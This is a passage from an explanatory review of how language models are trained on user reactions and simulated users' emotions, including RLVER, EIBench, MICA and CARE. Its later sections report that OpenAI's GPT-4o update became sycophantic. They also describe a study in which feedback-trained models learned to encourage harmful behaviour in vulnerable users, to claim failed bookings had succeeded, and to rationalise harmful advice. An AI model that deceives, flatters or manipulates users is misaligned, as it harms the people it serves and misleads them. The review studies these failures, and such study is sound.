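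2. The user sends the next message.
3. The software adds that message to the original prompt, with a note describing it as a future message to use for guidance. The model then recalculates the probability of every token in the reply it has already written.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that became more likely and lowers the probability of tokens that became less likely.

The size and direction of the change depend on a number called the advantage:

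A = log [ p(token | history, next message) / p(token | history) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the token, and the history includes the conversation so far and the part of the reply before the token. A is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

Suppose the model told the man, "First, write down what happened", and he answered, "I just needed you to listen." The model had given the brisk opening word "First" a probability of 0.20, but with his answer in the prompt, it gives the same word 0.05. The advantage is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, so training makes the model less likely to open with "First" in conversations like this one. A single update moves the probability only part of the way towards 0.05, and updates from other conversations also affect it.

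In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that he wanted only yes or no. In another, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" in the original draft get strongly negative advantages. The method can identify which words caused the problem, whereas a single label would apply to the whole reply.

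The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation usually trains one model to imitate a stronger one, but here the model learns to imitate the answers it would give itself if it had more information. The average of the advantage A over the tokens the model might have chosen equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Raising this average therefore brings the model's ordinary replies closer to those it would give in hindsight.

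This method could help models adjust better to people. A model that can tell from a complaint that someone wanted to be heard could learn to recognise similar people before they complain. But this depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly. If it took "I just needed you to listen" as a request for a shorter list, training would teach it to write shorter lists. If the man changed the subject because he felt ignored, the model would probably learn very little. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the advantages were close to zero in examples where the user's next message was unrelated to the reply.

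### What the training changed

For their main experiment, the researchers used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations rich in user feedback. About 6,000 had only one message and one reply, so they contained no user reaction to learn from. The remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation history, a reply and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in the experiment learned from reactions to other models' words. The update therefore only approximates the method described above.

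The table shows scores before and after training for two sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The middle column shows scores after training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general replies) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
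| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

Learning from the selected conversations improved the larger model on every benchmark, though most gains were small. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less able to interpret what users write. Ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvements did not come from copying those replies.

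None of these tests measures care for the user. A model can follow instructions better and still miss that someone is upset, or do what they ask even when it would harm them. The experiment shows that ordinary follow-up messages can improve a model without anyone labelling them, but not whether they can make it more empathic.

### Adapting to one person

The same method can adapt a model to an individual. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from this user's reactions. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed its style. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence,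 such as a dislike of filler praise, and kept the earlier ones.

These users were much easier to learn from than the man in the example. The researchers told them to comment only on the preferences in their profiles, and those preferences were about style. The same model that played the user also judged the results, with instructions to ignore whether the replies were correct. The experiments show that a model can change its habits quickly, but they don't test whether it can tell what a person wants at a given moment. Someone may want comfort on Monday and practical advice on Tuesday, and a model that has learned "he likes sympathy" could respond worse on Tuesday as a result.

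### Does the method give users what they want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, their method implicitly raises the user's hidden reward, a number for how much the user values a reply. They make two main assumptions. One is that users tend to send the messages that are most rewarding to them:

p(next message | history, reply) ∝ p(next message | history) × exp(r)

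Here r is the reward from that reply followed by that message. The other assumption is that the model uses the next message as an ideal statistician would, updating its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The advantage of a whole reply, averaged over the messages the user might send, is then:

average A = r(history, reply) − log Z(history, reply)

Z is the term that makes the probabilities of the possible next messages add up to 1.

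The researchers call these assumptions idealised, and they fit emotional conversations especially badly. A message such as "fine, whatever" is a poor guide to how much someone valued the reply. Another problem is that Z depends on the reply. If a reply were so comforting that the man would value it equally highly whatever he wrote next, log Z would equal the reward and the average advantage would be zero. A higher hidden reward therefore doesn't guarantee a higher advantage, even if both assumptions hold. The hidden reward also measures what the user wants, which can differ from what is good for him.

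### People and signals missing from the data

All the methods that learn from a user's next message miss the hurt user who closes the window without replying. Some of the 6,000 conversations that Kleine Buening and colleagues left out probably ended that way. A developer could treat leaving as a sign of failure, as one of the BlenderBot rules did, but that rule made the chatbot more provocative. Such a rule would also penalise a reply that let a tired man end the conversation and go to bed.

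Text also leaves out tone of voice and pauses, so the update would be the same whether the man said "I just needed you to listen" bitterly or with a laugh. In principle, a model that processes audio could re-score its reply based on how he said it. The experiments here used only text. They also kept only the last five messages before each reply, so a model could miss something important a user said early in a long conversation.

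Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards harmful behaviour. They suggest that the prompt the model uses to re-score a reply could include principles for interpreting feedback. In the case of the angry man with the resignation letter, one such principle might be to consider his interests as well as his annoyance. They do not test this idea in the paper.

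### Choosing what to learn from a message

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. The man might write, "I just needed you to listen. Also, HR closed last year, and can you find me a recipe for tomorrow?" Training on the whole message at once could teach the model things that apply only to him, or nothing useful.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split a user's reply into parts and compare each part with the original request. A part is a "Fix" if every good answer would have to satisfy it, such as a factual correction. It is a "Spec" if it describes one good answer among several, such as a request for a cooking analogy. Anything unrelated, unclear or in conflict with the request is "Null", and the model does not learn from it.

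Fixes change the model's default behaviour through the hindsight method. Specs train a separate set of added weights, called the Specialist. The Specialist takes the request and the default reply as input, then either keeps the reply or suggests a change. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, this selective method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for the original hindsight method. With a 14-billion-parameter model from the Ministral family, the selective method raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while the original method lowered it to 48.7.

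The Specialist also has to learn when to leave a reply unchanged. When Li and colleagues removed the training examples in which the reply should be kept, the Ministral model's accuracy on IFEval fell from 69.7 to 57.6 per cent. A chatbot that learns to offer sympathy might similarly need many examples of people who were content with a plain answer.

Emotional needs are hard to classify under this scheme because it judges feedback against the user's original request. The man asked what he should do. His reply, "I just needed you to listen," could count as a Spec, since a good answer could begin by acknowledging what happened. It could also count as Null because it conflicts with his request for advice, and the model would then discard the most informative sentence he wrote.

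Real feedback was also much harder to use than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues had another language model check whether each piece of feedback was relevant, specific, actionable and informative about what was wrong. Feedback met all four conditions for 97 per cent of tasks in the simulated data and 50.4 per cent in the data from real users. Personalisation, which was rapid with simulated users, would therefore probably be slower with real people.

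### When repeated updates damage a model

A wrong lesson can also affect later lessons, because the updated model produces the next day's conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with small Qwen3 models that worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study followed 127 such "lives", some for a year. In most, the model shopped for a simulated user in an online store.

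When the judge knew which purchases had really succeeded, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own work after seeing the user's reaction improved at first and then declined. In the year-long runs, their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to judge users' reactions. One version misclassified politeness as approval. After the shopping model failed to buy anything, a user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this the top score, and the shopping model trained on its failed attempt. Three of the five lives with this judge collapsed after the first night's training included one to three such messages. Even the much larger model that had labelled the judge's training data misclassified about half of the politely unhappy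 and sarcastic messages as approval, although it had written them.

A later version ignored the user's reaction unless it gave a clear verdict. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp could not establish why the scores fell. Across 97 of the lives, a higher share of failures among the lessons correlated with a lower final score (−0.81), though this is partly circular, because an already collapsed model produces more failures to learn from.

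The shopping results may not apply directly to conversation. The models were very small, and they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A customer-service test in the same study is more like emotional support, because the simulated customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. They thanked it sincerely, and the judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the accepted attempts were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Even with a judge that was given the true outcomes, it fell to 13 per cent, apparently because most of the lessons came from one kind of task.

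The man is in a similar position to those customers. He can tell at once whether a reply feels kind, but he may not know for weeks whether its advice improved things with his manager. If he thanks the model tonight, that is good evidence that the reply comforted him but much weaker evidence that it helped. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. For the man, that might mean asking him a month later how things are at work and training on his answer.

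## Training on the emotions of simulated users

Asking people weeks later how things turned out is slow, and many would never answer. Some researchers instead train models with a user simulator, a language model that plays a person with a history, a mood and a goal. The simulator can report the person's mood as a number after every reply, which avoids having to guess the mood behind a message like "fine, whatever", but the training then depends on how well that number matches what a real person would feel.

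In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this approach at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Their simulated users came from SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge), a framework that several of the same researchers had built to test how well models support people.

### The simulated person

To create each simulated user, a language model first invents a short character profile from three sentences of everyday conversation and a personality trait. The profile gives the character's name, age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. The model then writes the background to the character's problem, including what happened, what the character has already tried, and which kinds of reply would raise or lower their mood.

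The character also has a hidden intention, which the simulator may hint at but must not state. The 500 training scenarios cover eight intentions:

- to hear that they were not at fault (66 scenarios)
- to reflect on their own part and grow from it (66)
- to get a critical analysis of the underlying problems (66)
- to find deep empathy with their feelings, not just comfort (64)
- to have someone listen attentively (63)
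- to understand why other people acted as they did (60)
- to get advice that really helps (58)
- to receive sincere praise for what they did (57)

The man with the unpleasant manager could open with the same sentence whichever of these intentions he had. The model has to work out from his answers whether to question him, advise him or just listen, which is close to the standard of adjustment.

After each reply, the simulator goes through these steps:

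1. It describes what the reply was trying to convey.
2. It assesses whether the reply fits the person's purpose and hidden intention.
3. It writes out the person's private thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It moves the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by as much as 10 points.
5. It writes the person's next message in a tone that suits the new score.

At 100, the person can say thank you and goodbye. At a very low score, they break off the conversation. Otherwise it continues to a limit, which the paper gives as 10 turns in its main text and 8 in its appendix. The reward for the whole conversation is:

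r = e_T / 100

Here e_T is the emotion score at the end. If the man finishes at 75, the reward is 0.75.

### One update

Wang and colleagues tried two training algorithms. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model has four separate conversations with the same simulated person, and training compares the results. Suppose they end with scores of 40, 55, 70 and 75. The mean is 60, and the standard deviation is √[(20² + 5² + 10² + 15²) / 4], or about 13.7. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage:

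| Final score | Difference from the mean | Advantage | Effect on the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 | −1.46 | much less likely |
| 55 | −5 | −0.37 | slightly less likely |
| 70 | +10 | +0.73 | more likely |
| 75 | +15 | +1.10 | much more likely |

The advantages would be the same if every score were first divided by 100. A conversation's advantage depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. If the other three had ended at 85, 90 and 95, training would have discouraged the conversation that ended at 75.

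The other algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs only one conversation per simulated person. A second network estimates how well the conversation will go, and training reinforces replies that lead to a better result than the estimate.

### What the training achieved

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model with no specialised training in emotional support. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, simulated the users in both training and testing. The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, used 100 new scenarios with the same eight intentions. A second test covered everyday chat. Wang and colleagues also compared models that wrote out their reasoning before each reply with models that replied directly. In the table, a failure is a conversation that ended with an emotion score below 10.

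| Model | Support score | Support failures | Chat score | Chat failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 | 58% |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 | 30% |
| PPO, without reasoning | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 | 37% |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 | 42% |
| GRPO, without reasoning | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 | 40% |

The best version came close to GPT-4o, which scored 79.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in June 2025 with 82.4. It gained much less in everyday chat, where those two models scored 80.9 and 83.3. Its scores for other abilities changed little, falling from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions, and rising from 26.7 to 28.0 in coding.

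Written reasoning helped with both algorithms, especially PPO. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without it tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". Another language model graded the PPO versions on a five-point scale. The version with reasoning scored 3.44 for insight into the user's needs and 3.56 for depth of empathy, while the version without it scored higher on practical suggestions, at 3.77.

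Real people may be more guarded than these characters, so the researchers built a more reserved simulator that revealed less and improved its mood only when the model addressed the hidden intention. It reacted positively to 33.1 per cent of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4 per cent for the ordinary simulator. Training with the reserved simulator instead of the ordinary one lowered the PPO model's Sentient Benchmark score from 79.2 to 66.4 with reasoning, and from 61.7 to 19.8 without it.

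Models trained on more open users scored higher than models trained on reserved users, even when tested on reserved users, by 59.6 to 44.7 with reasoning and 47.7 to 25.9 without. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely says anything a reserved person likes, so it has few successes to learn from. But their best model still dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 when tested on reserved users. Part of this drop may come from the grading, since a stricter simulator would give the same conversation a lower score. The rest suggests that the model relied on users who were fairly easy to please, and the man who types "fine, whatever" is probably closer to the reserved kind.

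### Which reply helped?

Suppose the man ends a conversation at 70, so its advantage is 0.73, as in the table above. The first reply comforted him, the second upset him by suggesting that he had misread his manager, and the third made up for it. A single final score reinforces all three replies equally. Over many conversations, hurtful replies should appear more often in those with low final scores, but the model may need a great many examples to identify them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

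*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using the mood changes that the simulator already records. Its 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios cover four situations: comforting someone, keeping a boundary under pressure, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, and building rapport. The simulator rates the strength of the person's negative emotion and the quality of the relationship, each from 0 to 100. The final score is 0 if the person ends where they started, +100 for a realistic good outcome, and −100 for a clear breakdown.

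During training, each reply also gets a score of its own:

r = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

Training then adjusts the advantage of the whole conversation for each reply:

A(reply) = A(conversation) + 15 × (r − average r in the conversation)

Suppose the man's negative emotion falls by 6 points after the first reply, rises by 4 after the second and falls by 4 after the third, while the relationship improves or worsens by the same amounts. The three values of r are 0.06, −0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.02. The adjustments are +0.60, −0.90 and +0.30, so the replies have advantages of 1.33, −0.17 and 1.03. Training now discourages the second reply, even though the conversation went well overall. Because the adjustments add up to zero, they only redistribute credit within the conversation.

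This raised the score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4. The model reached only −4.9 when trained without the scores for individual replies, and +10.0 when trained without subtracting the average. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from +3.4 to +28.7. The best of the 15 off-the-shelf models in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored +23.0.

Some of the gain depended on which model simulated the users. Qwen3-Max did so in training. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced it, the trained 32B model scored +18.9, below seven of the off-the-shelf models. The 8B model's score fell to +16.6, with larger drops in comforting and rapport than in repairing trust or keeping boundaries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that judgements of warmth are more subjective, so two simulators are more likely to score it differently. On SAGE's support test, the 8B model's score rose from 16.3 to 28.7 after training.

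The models struggled most when they had to keep a boundary. All 15 off-the-shelf models left the simulated person worse off than at the start, and the trained 8B model reached only +0.2. Some models held the boundary rigidly and offered little comfort, while others wrote long, polite replies that didn't address the person's concern. Advising the man to hold back his resignation letter would pose the same difficulty.

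Scoring each reply by its immediate effect has a drawback here. If the suggestion about the manager upset the man but led him to reconsider, the method would still discourage it relative to the replies around it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, therefore include later effects. Their simulated users come from EMPA, a test that tracks how much a person still needs to be understood, to have their feelings recognised and to regain the ability to act. These three needs define a point (x, y, z), and its distance from zero measures how much support is still missing:

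d = √(x² + y² + z²)

The reward for a reply, which the researchers call the incremental distance reward, is the distance before the reply minus the distance after it. Using only the distance after the reply would penalize models that talk to people in serious distress. A clumsy reply that moves a nearly satisfied person from 3 to 4 would score better than a good reply that moves a desperate person from 10 to 8. The incremental reward gives the first reply −1 and the second +2.

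Training also calculates a return for each reply, which is its own reward plus the rewards of later replies, discounted by 5 per cent per turn. If an uncomfortable question has a reward of −0.5 and the next two replies earn 2 and 3, its return is −0.5 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95² × 3, or about 4.1. The method compares each return with those at the same turn in parallel conversations, and each immediate reward with those across the whole group. It gives the two comparisons equal weight.

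On EMPA, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 15.7 to 58.2. GRPO used the same rewards but added them into one total per conversation, and reached 28.2. A method that scored each reply separately by its immediate reward reached 50.3, so most of the advantage over GRPO seems to have come from scoring replies separately. Qwen3-8B started at 13.3 and reached 41.5 with the full method, 33.7 with GRPO and 36.9 with immediate rewards. The 7B model improved much less on two other tests of emotional intelligence, from 54.5 to 55.8 on EQ-Bench and from 51.5 to 54.2 on EmoBench.

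Zhang and colleagues also varied the language model that scored the replies during training. With three different graders, a trained model's average EMPA score varied by at most 2.7 points. The method evidently doesn't depend on one particular grader, but language models may share mistaken ideas about what comforts people.

### Criteria that change during a conversation

Even with credit for each reply, training can use the wrong criteria, because someone may need reassurance at first and practical help later. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, a method in which a language model writes a new rubric, or list of grading criteria, at every turn. Each rubric has criteria for understanding, emotional support and help with moving forward, with weights for the three that add up to 1.

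In one of their examples, a parent blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, and the rubric gives emotional support a weight of 0.45, understanding 0.30 and help with moving forward 0.25. In another, a user has a leaking pipe and a brother who doesn't respond, so the rubric swaps the weights for emotional support and help with moving forward. A reply that scored 0.9 for emotional support, 0.5 for understanding and 0.2 for help with moving forward would earn about 0.61 with the parent and 0.47 with the user with the leaking pipe.

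The rubric writer learned from about 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one. After training on these choices, it gave the most weight to emotional support early in conversations, but weighted understanding more heavily than support from around the eighth turn. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics favoured the reply people preferred in 59.4 per cent of cases, up from 49.3 per cent before any training. They favoured the other reply in 29.1 per cent and produced a tie in the rest.

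Huang and colleagues replaced RLVER's reward with these rubrics and ran the Sentient Benchmark with three newer language models as judges. The score rose from 46.5 to 91.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 53.1 to 98.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65.0 to 96.5 with GPT-5.5. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rubrics with equal weights scored 64.2, and those with changing weights but fixed criteria scored 41.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting the criteria to the moment, though the weights mattered too.

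### A better mood and a worse result

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured users' mood and practical success separately in systems that find information and make bookings. Success is easier to check in these tasks than in emotional support. The system has to provide the requested information, respect the user's conditions and complete any booking.

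Their simulator labels the user's emotion after a reply as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The system writes several possible replies at the same point in a conversation, and training compares the emotions that follow. This avoids part of the credit problem, because all the replies follow the same conversation.

When the researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on this emotion reward alone, average user sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404. But the share of tasks completed fell from 54.7 to 49.0 per cent, and the model's replies more often left out or invented details. Feng and colleagues conclude that such a system may please the simulated user with false or incomplete information. When they added a reward for completing the task, the completion rate rose to 58.0 per cent and average sentiment was 0.352.

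With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the emotion reward alone instead raised task success from 47.5 to 49.8 per cent. A decline like the Llama model's would be much harder to notice in emotional support, which has no equivalent of a completed booking.

### Is the empathy "genuine"?

Wang and colleagues describe their trained models as genuinely empathic and their reward as verifiable. In mathematics, a program can check an answer against the correct one. In RLVER, "verifiable" means the simulator derives each score from the profile and the conversation through written steps that researchers can inspect. This makes the score repeatable, but there is no independent fact about how an invented person feels. If DeepSeek-V3 overestimates how much people enjoy compliments, it will probably do so in thousands of conversations, and the trained model will learn to give more compliments.

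The researchers also say that SAGE scores correlate strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about relationships, and with ratings of empathy in individual messages. They do not specify whether people or another language model supplied the ratings, and ratings from people would be much stronger evidence. A correlation found before training may also weaken afterwards, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

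Tests with other judges suggest that part of the improvement is real and part is specific to RLVER's set-up. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, RLVER beat its untrained base model on the Sentient Benchmark by 33 to 46 points, depending on the judge. The original gain was 66 points, although the two teams may not have tested the same trained version. On EQBench3, which uses role-play and the analysis of conversations, RLVER showed no clear gain with any of the three judges. On EMPA, RLVER scored 26.1 and its base model 15.4 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, but RLVER scored slightly lower than the base model when Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5 was the judge.

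Wang and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which is raising the reward in ways the developers did not intend. They checked whether the models earned higher scores by writing more, and found that length did not explain the improvement. However, a model can also raise someone's mood with short replies that flatter or agree, which a word count would not detect.

Praise became much more common during training, and so did "deep empathy", a category whose frequency in the best model rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on the researchers' measure. This category includes recognising what a person has left unsaid, but also agreeing with their view and telling a similar story from one's own life. One sample story describes crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. A language model has no such memory, so some of what counts as deep empathy here could be made up.

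The eight hidden intentions limit this somewhat. A simulated user who wants critical analysis should not be satisfied with compliments, and 132 of the 500 users want either critical analysis or help reflecting on their own part. But the ordinary simulator sometimes responded well to general encouragement even when it missed the hidden intention, and many of the other users want praise or agreement.

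Wang and colleagues also plotted the models' style on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). The base model began at about −4.5, and the two versions with reasoning ended near +4. The researchers present this as a move towards genuine empathy. But an average shift this large could also be a new habit applied to everyone, since a model that adjusted to people would stay practical with users who wanted advice.

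The data on advice are better evidence of adjustment. Advice remained rare throughout training, but its average effect on the simulated person's mood changed from about −4 points to slightly positive in the PPO model with reasoning. The model may have learned when advice was welcome. It may also have learned to phrase advice in a way that DeepSeek-V3 rated more highly. The emotion score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

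### What people preferred

Huang and colleagues asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to choose among replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER without knowing which model had written them. The replies continued 50 existing conversations, and each person judged 30. Not counting ties, people chose CARE 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER 24.6 per cent and MICA 23.9 per cent. This supports the changing rubrics. It also shows how far people and simulators can differ, because MICA had scored 17 to 32 points higher than RLVER on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge, but people chose the two about equally often.

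The annotators read single replies to somebody else's problem, so their choices don't show how a person would feel after a whole conversation. The comparison also left out the untrained base model, so it cannot show whether RLVER's training made replies better or worse for people. Feng and colleagues did evaluate their booking system in conversations with real users, but those users had tasks to complete and were not looking for emotional support.

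In a larger comparison by Zhu and colleagues, people talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the one that handled it better. More than 4,000 of these judgements produced a ranking of the 15 off-the-shelf models, but not of the trained ones. This human ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the Qwen3-Max simulator and at 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other. These figures exclude each simulator's score for its own model, because both were biased towards their own. Qwen3-Max ranked itself third, compared with eleventh in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ranking, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked itself second, compared with tenth in Qwen3-Max's.

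People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, whereas Qwen3-Max had ranked them fourth and eighth. In a sample of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues noticed that Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", while Claude more often spoke as a helper from outside. Such differences seem to have affected the simulators' scores less than people's rankings, so a model trained only on those scores would be less likely to learn such phrasing.

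## What models learn when users' approval is the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after adding real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

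OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had seemed beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company initially judged that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

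An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If thumbs ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.56. Raising their share to half puts the flattering reply ahead, by 0.65 to 0.55, so training favours flattery.

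OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between models and how much they used it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well. It later called that the wrong decision.

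After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials went well, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might help a man who is grateful for help with an angry letter tonight and regrets sending it tomorrow, but it would do less for someone who is still satisfied months later with a chatbot that always takes his side.

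The episode is weak evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that separates their effects. Controlled experiments can change one thing at a time, but so far they have used simulated users.

### When users reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested the effect of thumbs ratings before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and then trained on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. The researchers used four settings:

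- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
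- In political chats, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, all the users' ratings encouraged harm, which is unrealistic, especially for the therapy-like chats. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated those chats with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and as few as 2 per cent rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model received a short description of each user, which suggested either that the person was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and give the others suitable advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call anyone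 gullible, so it could use other differences between the two groups.

This model adjusts to users rather well, but it uses that skill against the people who most need protection. When a model is rewarded for a user's approval, adjusting to that user is therefore poor evidence of concern for them.

The model's stated reasons were no more reliable. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, although training had not included written reasoning. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply.

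The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing in examples from safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like chats, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking chats the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

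Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected manipulation to be rewarded, so their results do not show how often it would arise in practice. They argue that it would arise even if only a small minority of real users gave feedback that rewarded it. Their model also had clues about which users would do this. Such clues may be missing from an ordinary conversation, and a model cannot easily infer whether the man wants to hear that his manager was wrong or wants an honest opinion.

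### Changing only the mix of users

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when it cannot see what each user wants. (This is not the team behind MICA.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using the simulated users and emotion reward from RLVER. Some of those users privately want validation, meaning they want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers changed only the share of such users, to 0, 12, 24.6 or 50 per cent, and did ten training runs in all.

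The 24.6 per cent figure matches RLVER's own mix, in which Wang and colleagues designed that share of users to want either sincere praise or reassurance that they were not at fault.

A model could earn more reward from these users by validating them while staying candid with everyone else, which the researchers call targeting. Or it could become more willing to endorse all users, which they call a threshold shift. To find out which happened, Zhang and colleagues gave the models 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum of personal disputes that Cheng and colleagues used. The forum's community had judged half of the posters to be at fault and the other half not to be.

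Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged the replies, labelling a reply as an endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A kind reply could still name a fault, and the judges rarely counted such replies as endorsements. Separating kindness from endorsement matters because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to sound warm can itself make it more sycophantic. Two people also labelled 150 of the replies without knowing the hypothesis. They agreed with each other on 132, and each judge matched them on at least 96 per cent of those.

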